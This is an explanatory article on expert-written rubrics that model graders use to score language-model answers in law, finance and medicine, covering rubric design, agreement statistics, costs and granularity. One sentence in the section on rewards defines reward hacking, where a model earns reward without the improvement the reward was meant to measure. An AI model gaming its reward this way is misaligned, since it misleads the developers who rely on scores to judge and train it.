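# Expert-written grading rubrics for open-ended and professional tasks

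## What a grading rubric is and why model graders use one

A grading rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or program uses to grade an answer. Teachers have long marked essays this way. Doctors, lawyers, financial analysts and other specialists now write rubrics for tasks from their own fields so that researchers can measure how well a language model (a program that produces text, such as ChatGPT or Claude) does those tasks. Usually a second language model, called a model grader, judge, autograder or verifier, grades each answer against the rubric. Researchers combine scores from many tasks into a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. Since about 2025, developers have also used the scores to train models to write higher-scoring answers.

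### Why a memo has no answer key

A one-line program can check a sum, but a credit memo, in which an analyst sets out a borrower's finances and recommends whether to lend, is harder to check. Suppose a bank needs a model to write one for Marlow Bottling, an invented drinks company that wants to borrow $12 million for five years. Marlow already owes $8 million and earns $5 million a year before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA, a rough measure of the cash a business has for paying its lenders). The bank's policy caps a borrower's total debt at 3.5 times EBITDA.

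Parts of this memo can be checked with arithmetic. With the new loan, Marlow would owe $20 million, which is 4.0 times EBITDA and over the cap. But careful analysts could disagree about the recommendation. One would decline the loan. Another would offer $9.5 million, which brings the debt to exactly 3.5 times EBITDA. A third would argue for the full amount as an exception because Marlow has long contracts with supermarkets. All three could write good memos, but any of their memos would be bad if it didn't mention the breach until page four.

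Waiting to see whether Marlow repays doesn't help much either, because bad loans sometimes get repaid. *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of grading methods on 30 legal tasks, makes the same point about court briefs. A strong brief for summary judgment (a request that the judge decide without a trial) can fail because of bad facts or an unsympathetic judge, and a weak one can win when the law plainly favours its side. Grading briefs by whether they win might mostly measure the strength of the cases. Medical advice has the same problem, since most headaches pass whatever the doctor recommends, and the best reply to a vague complaint may be another question.

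Without a key, the easiest approach is to ask a model grader for one overall score, such as 7 out of 10, which needs no preparation. But the score is hard to interpret, since a 7 for the Marlow memo could mean the memo is clearly written but has the wrong ratio, or is muddled but has the right one. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubrics for language models, object to single scores because they combine several judgements into one coarse signal.

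In comparative judgement, the grader picks the better of two answers instead of scoring each on a scale, and a statistical procedure turns many such choices into a ranking. The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign a value to one. A lawyer can also find one brief more persuasive than another without defining persuasiveness. The drawback, as Yang and colleagues note, is that a ranking does not break down into criteria that someone could reuse or audit.

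With a rubric, an expert writes down the reasons for awarding points before seeing the answers. This takes expert time at the start, but afterwards anyone can see where each point came from. However, a rubric covers only what its writer foresaw, so it can miss qualities that experienced readers recognise but struggle to name. Graders also let their general impression of a piece influence their marks on single items (the halo effect). On the legal tasks in *JUDGMENTBENCH*, choosing between two answers recovered the intended order of quality better than rubric scoring did.

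### One criterion at work

For the Marlow memo, a credit officer might write this criterion and give it a weight of 8 points:

> States that total debt after the new loan would be 4.0 times EBITDA.

The model grader receives the request, the memo, the criterion and an instruction to answer "met" or "not met", often with a short reason. Suppose the memo contains the sentence "Pro forma for the new facility, leverage rises to 4.0x." A search for the words "total debt" would miss it. A language model can recognize that "leverage" here means debt divided by EBITDA, so it should mark the criterion as met, and an ordinary program then adds 8 points. If the memo had divided only the new loan by EBITDA and reported 2.4x, the right mark would be "not met", and the program would add no points.

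The grader needs little knowledge of banking to do this, because the credit officer has already worked out the ratio and decided that a memo without it is poor. The criterion with the 4.0 figure belongs to a task-specific rubric, which is written for one prompt. A generic rubric, which serves many prompts, might instead include the criterion "Analyses the borrower's debt accurately". That criterion fits every credit memo, but the grader would have to find the right figure itself.

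Some criteria deduct points. The officer could add "Recommends lending the full $12 million without mentioning the 3.5 cap" with a weight of minus 6. Marking a negative criterion like this one as "met" means that the fault is present. The legal rubrics that Yang and colleagues used come from BigLaw Bench, a private set of 100 tasks from the legal software company Harvey. These rubrics award points for structure, style and substance, and deduct them for irrelevant material and for hallucinations, which are facts that a model has made up. Legal experts wrote the rubrics, and other legal experts reviewed them.

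Experts don't do the grading as well mainly because it would be expensive. For 30 tasks, Yang and colleagues collected about 3,000 judgements from practising attorneys, half of them rubric scores and half choices between two answers, and valued the attorneys' time at about $48,500. Much of that time was unpaid, so the figure is an estimate of what it would have cost. A benchmark needs new grades for every new model, and a training run can need far more grades than that.

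### Where rubrics come from

Schools and universities had this problem long before language models existed. *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), a study from the American testing organisation ETS, analysed the grades that 53 readers gave to 300 papers by college freshmen. The readers were English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives, and they could give any of nine grades. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. The median correlation between two readers was .31, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that their grades rise and fall together perfectly. Squaring .31 gives about 0.1, so a typical pair of readers shared about a tenth of the variation in their grades.

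The researchers wanted to see how people disagree when nobody controls the grading, so they did not try to produce agreement, and the mix of professions presumably widened the spread. The makeup of the disagreement is therefore more useful than its size. More than half of the variation was random or peculiar to one reader, but there was also a substantial core of agreement on the general merit of the papers. Most of the systematic differences came down to five "schools of thought", groups of readers with similar standards. The researchers identified these groups by factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few common patterns behind many correlations.

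A written list of criteria can plausibly reduce the noise in grading, because every reader looks for the same things. When readers disagree because they belong to different schools of thought, the list cannot determine which school is right, so whoever writes it in effect chooses one.

Diederich later produced his own scale for student essays, which Haswell, in *Paul B. Diederich?*, a review of Diederich's collected papers, dates to 1966 and calls analytic. With an analytic rubric, the grader marks each quality separately, typically on a scale of three to five levels, whereas with a holistic rubric the grader weighs everything at once and gives one mark. According to a guide from the Higher Education Quality Council of Ontario (HEQCO, 2020), which adapts a 2007 review by Jonsson and Svingby, analytic rubrics are often more accurate for judging an individual student. Holistic ones seem easier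 and cheaper for large-scale testing, where only the results of a whole population matter.

An extra criterion takes a teacher more minutes on every essay, but it takes a model grader only a little more computing. This is probably part of the reason benchmarks use very long lists of criteria, even though their resemblance to large-scale testing might suggest holistic scores.

Chen and colleagues, who take their levels from Susan Brookhart and other writers on educational assessment, add a third, the atomic rubric, in which each criterion is a single yes-or-no statement. They place HealthBench, a medical benchmark from 2025, in this group. For the Marlow memo, a holistic grader would give 7 out of 10, an analytic grader might give 3 out of 5 for financial analysis, and an atomic grader would mark the criterion on the 4.0 ratio as met. Many education researchers would call a list of yes-or-no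 items a checklist, because to them a rubric describes what work looks like at each level of quality. Work on language models uses "rubric" for both.

The survey also defines a good rubric by four properties: explicit criteria, an explicit structure, criteria that are independent of each other, and criteria that different graders can check with the same result. Independence is the hardest of these to achieve. A memo that gets Marlow's ratio wrong will very likely miss the breach of the cap too, so if the rubric has a separate criterion for each, the memo would lose points twice for one mistake.

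Rubrics seem to have partly fixed the disagreement among teachers. Reddy and Andrade (2010), in *A review of rubric use in higher education*, report that studies of raters tend to show that rubrics "can lead to a relatively common interpretation of student performance". They add that studies of validity (whether the marks measure what they should) repeatedly discuss the clarity of the rubric's language.

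### How a score becomes a reward

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. Post-training then teaches it to answer questions usefully. In one part of post-training, the model learns to copy good examples. In another part, called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely.

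Suppose the model in training writes three memos on Marlow that earn 14, 11 and 5 points, an average of 10. In one common method, the algorithm makes the first two memos slightly more probable and the third less probable, in proportion to each score's distance from the average. Then the model writes new memos, and the cycle repeats for thousands of steps on many different prompts. The algorithm uses only the scores, so the model gets no explanation of what was wrong with the third memo.

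In mathematics and programming, software can score a model's answer by comparing it with a known answer or running the code, and developers have trained models very successfully on such checks. For open-ended work, the standard source of scores was human preference. People choose between pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict their choices, and its predictions serve as the reward. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback.

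A rubric offers another source. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

reward = w₁ × s₁ + w₂ × s₂ + … + w_K × s_K

Here K is the number of criteria, each w is a weight and each s is the grader's mark, for instance 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met". The two criteria from the Marlow rubric would contribute 8 × s₁ − 6 × s₂. Training usually maximises this reward minus a penalty that grows as the model's answers drift from those of a reference copy, often the model as it was before this stage. The penalty keeps training for a higher score from damaging the model's general abilities. In an earlier version of this approach, Mu and colleagues (2024) used written rules as direct rewards for safe behaviour.

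A model grader needs to be more reliable for training than for a benchmark. If it is too generous to memos that sound confident, a benchmark score will be somewhat wrong, but training will reward the model for sounding confident thousands of times. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model gains reward without the improvement that the reward was meant to measure.

### Measuring whether two graders agree

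Researchers compare a model grader's marks with an expert's before relying on the grader. For example, they might compare 100 judgements, each on one criterion for one answer.

| | Model grader: met | Model grader: not met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: met | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Expert: not met | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two agree on 60 + 20 = 80 judgements, so raw agreement is 0.80. That flatters the grader, because two people who marked at random would also agree quite often if both said "met" most of the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts this luck. Each grader marks "met" 70% of the time, so by chance both would mark "met" on 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the judgements and "not met" on 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Chance agreement is therefore 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance:

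kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than luck.

Macro F1 treats the expert's marks as correct and asks how well the model grader finds each label. F1 combines two fractions. Precision is the share of the grader's "met" marks that the expert shares, here 60 of 70, or 0.857. Recall is the share of the expert's "met" marks that the grader found, also 60 of 70. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that leans towards the lower figure, and since they are equal it is 0.857 as well. For "not met", precision and recall are both 20 of 30, so F1 is 0.667. Macro F1 is the plain average of the two labels:

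macro F1 = (0.857 + 0.667) / 2 ≈ 0.76

The averaging matters because "not met" is the rarer label and often the one people care about. A grader that marked every criterion as met would still reach 0.70 raw agreement with the same expert, but its kappa would be 0. Its macro F1 would be only 0.41, because its F1 on "not met" would be 0.

Kappa depends on how often graders mark criteria as met. If agreement stays at 80% and the disagreements still split 10–10, but both graders mark "met" on 75 judgements and "not met" on only 5, chance agreement rises to 0.745 and kappa falls to about 0.22. Macro F1 drops too, to 0.61. The grader has made the same number of mistakes as before, so it is hard to compare kappa between a rubric that most answers satisfy and one that many answers fail.

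## Choosing the task and the experts, and drafting the criteria

Teams that build expert rubrics mostly work in the same order. They pick a task that professionals do, write the request to include the facts an answer depends on, and recruit experts who can judge the answers. These experts list what a good answer contains and what weak answers get wrong. A second expert edits the list, and then software checks it. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes these steps for a public benchmark from the data company Scale AI, for which 182 professionals wrote 1,100 tasks in law and finance and 19,356 criteria.

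### A loan with a disputed add-back

The Marlow Bottling memo was about whether to make a loan. Once a company has a loan, it must meet the loan's conditions, and its finance department routinely checks that it does. Suppose Tarn Logistics, another invented company, has $180 million of debt and EBITDA of $40 million, and its loan agreement caps debt at 4.0 times EBITDA. Every quarter, Tarn's finance director tells the lender in a signed certificate whether the company is within the cap.

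This quarter, management has added $5 million of restructuring costs back to EBITDA, arguing that they are a one-off. Many loan agreements allow this, but Tarn's doesn't. With the add-back, the ratio is 180 / 45 = 4.0, which is exactly at the cap and would comply. Under the agreement, it is 180 / 40 = 4.5, which is a breach. Tarn then has 15 days to fix the breach (the cure period) before the lender can demand repayment. The finance director asks a language model for a credit memo on the company's position.

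Real companies' adjusted profit figures cause similar trouble. *BigFinanceBench* (Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of financial research from the company Rogo, includes a question about Dayforce, whose management reported adjusted operating profit of $410.5 million for 2024. The question is whether that figure is too high if software development spending counts as a real cost. Counting it lowers the figure by $90.1 million, to $320.4 million. A model that repeats management's number gets both the Dayforce and Tarn questions wrong.

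### Picking a task from real practice

Scale asked its professionals for questions that they or their colleagues would care about, or that clients send them. The questions had to require analysis, interpretation or creative thinking, and Scale discouraged exam-like questions. Each person wrote only on topics within their own expertise, but 26% of the finance tasks and 47% of the legal ones are written from a non-expert's point of view. In about 30% of tasks, the writer first built up context by exchanging messages with an openly available model for up to ten turns. The criteria for these tasks apply only to the final reply.

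*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, began with more than 50,000 questions that real users had asked. The team scored them for difficulty, completeness, practical value, legal relevance and answerability, kept 622 for experts to work on, and rewrote those that were valuable but badly worded. Legal experts also wrote 250 questions in the style of the judicial examination. Most of the strong models scored higher on the exam questions than on the real consultations. Kimi K2.6, for instance, earned 82% of the available points on the exam questions and 73% on the consultations. This supports Scale's dislike of exam questions, although the two kinds of task also had rubrics of very different length, which may explain part of the gap.

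Filtering for completeness and answerability removes some of the mess that makes legal advice hard. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026), another Chinese legal benchmark, deliberately keeps it. Its tasks come from court judgments, consultation records and law firms' cases, and its invented clients ramble, leave out awkward facts and claim that someone "defrauded" them when the legal term for what happened is different.

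Some teams also select for difficulty. At Rogo, a question qualified only if the company's own research agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini had answered it wrongly, and its writer had to record how they failed. Reviewers accepted questions that were hard because they needed specialist method, such as removing Ford's lending arm from a valuation of the car maker. They rejected questions that only combined many simple lookups. *Xpertbench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026), a benchmark covering seven professional fields, also kept tasks that were hard for current models, but dropped edge cases in favour of common work. Each expert could submit at most three tasks, so that no one person's habits dominated.

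Choosing difficult tasks keeps a benchmark useful for longer, but it changes what the score means. The best system in Wang and colleagues' evaluation earned 58.8% of the points. Because the authors had discarded the questions that models could already answer, that score is weak evidence of how much of an analyst's ordinary week the system could do. They also caution that the benchmark doesn't reflect how often each kind of work comes up.

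The Tarn task would probably pass all of these filters. It comes up every quarter, it requires reading a definition rather than looking up a number, and a model could easily accept management's figure without checking it.

### Stating the facts that settle the answer

If the finance director only asks "Are we within our debt cap?", the answer depends on how the agreement defines EBITDA. A model that accepted the add-back would be making a common assumption, and a rubric that marked it down would penalize a guess. So the request should include the relevant clauses, the test date and the fact that the reader signs the certificate. It shouldn't say that the add-back is invalid, because then the model only has to divide 180 by 40.

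Legal tasks often lack a key fact, which is where the events took place. Scale encouraged its experts to hint at the jurisdiction when it mattered, and the finished tasks cover 114 countries and dependencies and 47 US states and territories. In one, a New Hampshire client filmed a police officer from his own driveway and is charged with felony wiretapping. New Hampshire requires every party to consent to a recording, and its wiretapping statute differs from the one in neighbouring Massachusetts, so an expert couldn't write firm criteria without knowing the state. Naming the jurisdiction also makes it possible to tell a model that doesn't know the law from one that wrongly assumes where the user lives.

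Rogo's rules are stricter. A question must refer to a fixed point in time, so that the answer doesn't change when a company files new accounts, and authors could not use phrases like "the latest quarter". They also had to state any assumption that wasn't obvious, along with units and rounding. For example, one question asks how fast the recurring revenue of Udemy's business arm will grow in a year. It specifies that customer retention settles at the rate Udemy reports for large customers, which is 97%, and that new customers add $25 million. Starting from $527.20 million, the calculation is:

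527.20 × 0.97 + 25 = 536.38, which is growth of 1.74%

Any competent analyst will get 1.74%, so the criterion for the final answer is easy to grade. But the task no longer tests whether the analyst can choose a sensible retention rate, which is arguably the hardest part of a forecast. Rogo excluded opinion questions altogether. This makes its rubrics unusually dependable, but they don't test the open-ended judgement that led people to use rubrics.

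Even careful teams make drafting mistakes. The Dayforce question refers to "last year", and one criterion awards two points for identifying 2024 as the latest fiscal year. Rogo assembled the benchmark between September 2025 and March 2026, so a model answering in spring 2026 could reasonably have chosen 2025.

A task should leave facts out when it tests whether the model notices that they are missing. In the consultation tasks that Shi and colleagues wrote, each criterion names a decisive fact that the client left out, and the model earns credit for asking about it. A version of the Tarn task could omit the loan agreement and include the criterion "Asks how the loan agreement defines EBITDA".

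### Qualifying the writers

For the legal half of PRBench, Scale required experts to have a JD (the American law degree) or a foreign equivalent. For finance, it required a master's degree, the Chartered Financial Analyst qualification or at least six years of experience. It also checked CVs and ran its own assessments.

Credentials like these show that someone knows the subject, but writing criteria is a separate skill. ByteDance therefore gave candidates an exam in their field, then had a senior expert review their work on a trial task done under the same instructions as the real work. Rogo's experience suggests why this helps. Its 52 authors were mostly current or former investment bankers and private equity investors, and at first reviewers' comments were mainly about how to write a rubric. Once the authors had learned the format, the comments moved on to finance.

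Rogo's authors wrote an average of about 18 questions each, compared with about six for each of Scale's professionals, so one person's taste can have more influence on the finance benchmark. A single reviewer also audited more than a quarter of Rogo's questions.

Shi and colleagues recruited 39 legal experts, all practising lawyers or doctoral students who had passed China's national legal qualification exam. To check the work in a senior role, they chose the 17 whose approach most closely matched their own requirements. This makes the rubrics more consistent, but it also decides in advance which school of thought the rubrics follow, much as would have happened if Diederich and his co-authors had kept only the readers who agreed with their own grading of the essays.

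### Listing what a good answer contains

Most teams have the expert write a reference answer before any criteria, as Chen, Li and colleagues, Rogo and ByteDance all did. Writing the answer first makes the expert do the task, which exposes gaps in the request, and gives them something to break down into criteria. Graders don't look for an exact match with it. For Tarn, the reference answer might be half a page that recalculates the ratio, explains why the add-back doesn't count and sets out the finance director's next steps.

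Scale gave its experts five rules for turning this knowledge into criteria. The table lists each rule with a draft criterion for Tarn that would break it.

| Rule in PRBench | What it requires | A draft that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Constructive | The criterion is correct and precise | "States that EBITDA is $45 million" |
| Mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive | No criterion repeats another, and together they cover a perfect answer | "Concludes that Tarn has breached the cap", followed by "States that Tarn is over the limit" |
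| Atomic | Each criterion covers one thing | "Gives the ratio as 4.5 and names the cure period" |
| Objective | The criterion is true or false, and most readers would agree which | "Explains the breach well" |
| Self-contained | The criterion includes everything the grader needs | "Gives the correct ratio" |

The last rule matters because a model grader is often given one criterion at a time, and a grader that has to work out the ratio itself may well make the same mistake that is in the memo. Rogo's version of the rule also bans wording like "uses the above calculation", because the grader may not have that calculation.

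A credit officer who followed these rules might end up with six criteria for the Tarn memo:

- C1: States that Tarn's debt is 4.5 times its EBITDA.
- C2: Concludes that Tarn has breached the cap.
- C3: States that Tarn has 15 days to cure the breach.
- C4: States that the loan agreement does not allow the $5 million add-back.
- C5: Advises telling the lender before signing the certificate.
- C6 (negative): States that Tarn complies with the cap.

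The officer also weights each criterion, since the 15 days matter less than the breach. None of the six criteria repeats another, but they aren't independent, just as the ratio and the breach in Marlow's memo aren't. A response that accepts the add-back would probably fail C1, C2 and C4 and trigger C6.

Experts who work alone will forget different things. One lawyer always remembers to ask which province a client lives in, and another never does. Chen, Li and colleagues dealt with this by having their experts agree on shared standards before anyone wrote a rubric. The standards cover eight situations that recur in legal advice:

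- emergencies that need immediate legal action
- missing information
- questions where the jurisdiction matters
- the drafting of legal documents
- the difference between lay and professional readers
- legal uncertainty
- how deep the analysis should go
- requests that are illegal or unethical

The standards divide each situation into several cases and describe the right response to each. For example, a good answer asks for legally relevant facts when they are missing, but doesn't stall by asking questions when the facts are complete. The experts then wrote criteria for every question, some derived from the standards and some specific to the case.

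HealthBench, the medical benchmark, also reuses some criteria across conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed physicians' grades on 34 such criteria, called "consensus" criteria. The groups they fall into include emergency referrals and seeking more context, which correspond closely to the first two legal standards.

Chen, Li and colleagues also set six principles for individual criteria. Five match Scale's rules almost exactly, and under the sixth, task relevance, experts should not add requirements that go beyond the question. Chen, Li and colleagues also ask only for "relatively complete" rubrics, which seems more realistic than Scale's demand that the criteria be exhaustive, since no one can list every good thing a legal answer might contain.

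Rogo's test is stricter. An author should include a step only if at least 95 of 100 finance experts would agree that it belongs in any perfect answer, whatever legitimate method the answer uses. This avoids penalizing an analyst who reaches the right figure by a different method. Nobody polls 100 experts, and Wang and colleagues describe the 95-of-100 standard as a way of thinking rather than a threshold they tested.

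C1 to C4 would pass easily, because anyone who reads the agreement must accept them. C5 is less certain. Most advisers would tell the finance director to talk to the lender before signing, but some would want lawyers to look at the agreement first, and others would try to raise new equity within the 15 days and approach the lender with the problem partly solved. C5 might have to be dropped under Rogo's test. It could stay under Scale's rules, since PRBench has a category for practical advice, and the advice may be the most useful line in the memo for a finance director.

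These rules are hard to follow in practice. In the New Hampshire rubric, four criteria depend on whether the police officer could reasonably expect privacy or expect not to be recorded, and two of these apply the question separately to the driveway and the house. An answer that overlooks the issue therefore loses credit four times. In a sample finance task, one criterion requires all four steps in a list, which seems to conflict with the rule that criteria should be atomic.

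### Listing the faults

A rubric with only positive criteria can reward contradictory answers. Suppose the memo reports both ratios, says that Tarn is in breach on one reading and compliant on the other, and leaves the finance director to choose. A lenient grader could mark C1 and C2 as met, but C6 would penalize the memo for also stating that Tarn complies.

C6 is also the only criterion that distinguishes a memo that never reaches a conclusion from one that tells the director to sign. Both fail C2, but the second is much worse.

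One LexRubric question has the same pair of criteria. A courier leaves a package at the wrong door. Qian, who lives there, believes it is his, opens it and plays with the flying disc inside. The next day the courier asks for it back and Qian refuses. According to the reference answer, this is not fraud because Qian deceived nobody to get the disc, although keeping it may be unlawful in other ways. The rubric awards seven points for disagreeing that Qian committed fraud and deducts five for calling his refusal fraud. On this issue, a wrong answer therefore scores twelve points below a right one, and an answer that avoids the issue scores seven below.

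Negative criteria can also discourage padding. PRBench's instructions give the example of deducting points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code (which covers corporate spin-offs) when it is irrelevant to the question. Positive criteria can't do this, because a model could meet them by mentioning every section it knows.

Reading weak model answers is probably the best way to find faults for a rubric. An expert who imagines mistakes will think of the ones a junior colleague makes, but language models make some odd ones. For example, Shi and colleagues found that several leading models cited statutes that no longer apply. Rogo had notes on model failures for every question but used them only to show that the question was hard. Rogo's and ByteDance's benchmarks both use weights from 1 to 10, so neither deducts points.

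Scale told its experts to phrase every criterion as something present in the answer, whether good or bad. If C6 instead read "Does not state that Tarn complies" and carried positive points, a blank answer would earn those points.

### Having a second expert edit, then running checks

At Scale, a second expert in the same field reviewed and edited each task and sent comments to the author. Experts who hadn't written the tasks then judged whether each criterion was sound and relevant, and they endorsed 93.9% of the criteria.

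Each of Rogo's reviewers worked out the answer independently before looking at the criteria, because every correct answer will lose points if the rubric contains a wrong figure. The author and the reviewer then discussed the question until they agreed. The review logs contain substantive comments or edits for 748 of the 928 questions. The true share is probably higher, since people often replaced a long exchange with a final "looks good".

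Some errors still got through. The published excerpt of a rubric about payouts to Spotify's executives lists the same criterion twice, each time giving one point for naming Christian Luiga as an executive. The author probably meant one of them for Alex Norström, who appears in a later criterion about severance pay. The error affects only one point, but a second reader can easily miss this kind of mistake because both lines look right.

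Chen, Li and colleagues had three experts write separate candidate rubrics for every task, which reviewers then merged into one. An editor who starts from someone else's draft tends to fix what is there and may not notice what is missing. Three separate drafts expose omissions, because one lawyer's list will contain something the others forgot. They also cost roughly three times as much as one draft.

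For the Tarn memo, a second credit officer would probably tighten the wording. She might ask whether C5 covers a memo that advises requesting a waiver from the lender. Requesting a waiver implies telling the lender, but a literal grader could mark C5 as not met.

Software can catch some problems with criteria. Scale automatically checked whether criteria followed its design rules, such as being objective and self-contained. This tests the wording, but not whether the criteria reward the right answers.

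Chen, Li and colleagues tried to check that too. They had three models from the same family, Qwen3-235B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-4B, answer every question. The numbers give each model's size in billions of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). Larger models in a family are usually better, so scores should rise with size. When the order was clearly wrong or the scores hardly differed, the team flagged the task. A model-assisted workflow then looked for defects in the rubric, such as vague criteria, and legal experts approved every change. The team dropped tasks that still didn't separate the three models. Experts had worked on 872 tasks, and the finished benchmark has 649.

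This is a clever way to find broken rubrics, but it can also flag tasks where the smaller model gives the better answer. That may happen on some legal questions, perhaps because the smaller model is brief and doesn't speculate. Dropping tasks where all three models score alike also removes some that are very easy or very hard. The remaining benchmark will separate strong models from weak ones neatly, partly because the team kept the tasks that did so.

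### Six sets of expert rubrics

The table compares six sets of rubrics in which experts wrote or approved the criteria for each task. The HealthBench totals come from a list of earlier benchmarks by Akyürek and colleagues, and the number of physicians comes from Borgohain and Mariathas.

| Rubric set | Field | Tasks | Criteria | Criteria per task | Who wrote them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medicine | 5,000 | 48,562 | 9.7 | Physicians, from a group of 262 |
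| PRBench | Law and finance | 1,100 | 19,356 | 17.6 | 182 lawyers and finance professionals |
| LexRubric | Chinese law | 649 | 12,337 | 19.0 | Lawyers and law PhD students, three per task |
| PLawBench | Chinese law | 850 | about 12,500 | about 15 | 39 lawyers and PhD students |
| BigFinanceBench | Financial research | 928 | 15,656 | 16.9 | 52 finance professionals, with 12 reviewers |
| XpertBench | Seven professional fields | 1,346 | about 22,700 | 17 | Experts, starting from drafts by a language model |

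Some of these figures are approximate or seem inconsistent. ByteDance gives only averages for each field, so the total of 22,700 is an estimate calculated from them. It says most of its rubrics have 15 to 40 criteria, but the averages in its seven fields range from 15 to 19, so long rubrics must be rare. Shi and colleagues list 550 criteria for PLawBench's 60 consultation tasks, about nine each, but give an average of 21.

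Five of the six sets average between 15 and 19 criteria per task. Akyürek and colleagues report a minimum of 10 and a maximum of 30, so instructions to writers probably explain some of this similarity. The number of criteria also varies within sets. In LexRubric, consultation questions average 22 criteria and exam questions about 10, presumably because a client's muddled account raises more issues than a tidy exam question.

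The criteria also differ in kind. PLawBench's graders can give part marks on a single item, and Chen, Li and colleagues object that many of its items combine several requirements. BigFinanceBench breaks calculations into small steps, so its Dayforce question has 30 criteria, the first of which awards a point for identifying the company's stock ticker. Thirty criteria of that sort may be less demanding than the six for Tarn.

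### What a rubric costs

Experts' time is the main cost, and few teams publish what they pay. Wang and colleagues say only that they paid competitive professional rates. Chen, Li and colleagues paid each expert between $44.10 and $73.50 per task for the reference answer and the rubric, depending on difficulty. With three experts on each of 872 tasks, the total came to about $154,000.

That is about $177 for each task the experts worked on. Only 649 tasks were kept, so the cost per kept task was about $237, or roughly $12 per criterion. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the cost of running models.

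These payments would probably be too low to hire American lawyers. Shi and colleagues report that their similarly qualified experts needed an average of three hours per task. If Chen, Li and colleagues' experts took as long, they earned about $15 to $25 an hour.

Writing a rubric costs the same however many answers it is used to grade. Chen, Li and colleagues spread that cost over answers from 18 models, which brought it down to about $13 per answer before any grading. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, the attorneys' time cost about $16 per judgement, and grading more answers wouldn't lower that.

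Each additional task needs its own rubric at full price. At the Chinese rate of $177 per rubric, rubrics for PRBench's 1,100 tasks would cost about $195,000, and a training run could use many more tasks. ByteDance had language models write the first drafts of its rubrics, partly to save experts' effort.

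## How narrow each criterion should be

Rubrics take a lot of expensive expert time, mainly because every task needs new criteria. A team could save that time by writing a few broad criteria once and using them for every task, but only if grading with broad criteria works well enough. Researchers call the narrowness of criteria "granularity". The table shows four levels of granularity for the Tarn memo, which has to establish whether the company has broken its 4.0 cap on debt.

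| Level | What the grader decides | Tasks it fits |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | "How good is this memo, from 1 to 10?" | Any |
| Broad axes | "The memo is accurate" | Any |
| Clusters of related criteria | "Uses the loan agreement's own definitions when testing a debt limit" | Any memo about loan conditions |
| Single-fact checks for one prompt | "States that Tarn's debt is 4.5 times its EBITDA" | Only this one |

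Suppose a memo accepts management's $5 million add-back and reports a ratio of 4.0. A grader using the cluster criterion could easily pass it as accurate, because the arithmetic works and the memo reads well. To fail it, that grader has to read the loan agreement and apply it, while a grader using the single-fact check only has to notice that the ratio isn't 4.5.

### Four levels tested on medical answers

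*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) compared these levels on HealthBench questions. The physicians' criteria for each question served as the single-fact checks. HealthBench also defines 37 criteria that apply across many questions, and five broad axes: accuracy, communication quality, completeness, context awareness and instruction following.

Each test used two answers to the same question, a good one written by a physician and a bad one written by the model Qwen3-30B. To produce the bad answer, Dhole and Agichtein gave Qwen3-30B the question along with criteria from other, randomly chosen questions, and told it to follow those criteria. Qwen models of several sizes then graded both answers, one criterion per prompt. An answer's score was the points it earned divided by the positive points available. With no rubric, the grader gave each answer a single score.

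The single-fact checks consistently identified the physician's answer more often than the other levels did. The 37 shared criteria also worked better than no rubric. Graders often marked the coarser criteria as met for both answers, which produced many ties. Some ties are unavoidable with so few criteria, since five yes-or-no axes with equal points allow only six possible totals.

The design favours narrow criteria, though. A model that writes to fit another question's criteria will probably produce a fluent, polite answer that misses the details of the actual question, and single-fact checks are very good at catching that. Two answers from competing commercial models would differ less obviously. The physicians' answers weren't outstanding either. On a sample of 300 questions, a small Qwen grader using the physicians' own criteria gave them only about 37% of the available points on average.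 The experiment is good evidence that narrow criteria catch missing specifics, but weaker evidence that they can rank two strong answers.

Chen and colleagues cite a study of computer code in which question-specific rubrics did far better than generic ones. Generic rubrics have also done poorly as training rewards. But Chen and colleagues cite another study in which detailed rubrics helped graders on reasoning tasks and hurt them on coding tasks, where the extra detail added irrelevant criteria.

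### Met or not met, or marks on a scale

A criterion like "gives the ratio as 4.5" can be marked yes or no, but depth of analysis is harder to judge that way. *ICBCBench* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses graded scales for long financial research reports. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China led the benchmark, and experts from more than 40 organisations contributed.

ICBCBench grades each report with a 100-point rubric, typically split into 4 to 6 dimensions and 12 to 16 sub-dimensions. For example, the rubric for a report on banks' digital operations has four dimensions worth 30, 25, 20 and 25 points, and 12 sub-dimensions worth 5 to 10 points each. One sub-dimension gives up to 10 points for how thoroughly the report follows new customers from advertising to active accounts.

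On a scale like this, one grader can easily give a 7 to work that another would give a 5. Written anchors are meant to prevent this by describing the work that earns each mark or range of marks. In the digital operations rubric, a report earns 9 or 10 points for a clear, workable process with precise definitions at every stage. It earns 6 to 8 if the framework is largely complete but lacks detail in places, and 0 to 5 if it mostly lists concepts. Unlike a label such as "excellent", these descriptions include features a grader can look for, such as definitions at every stage.

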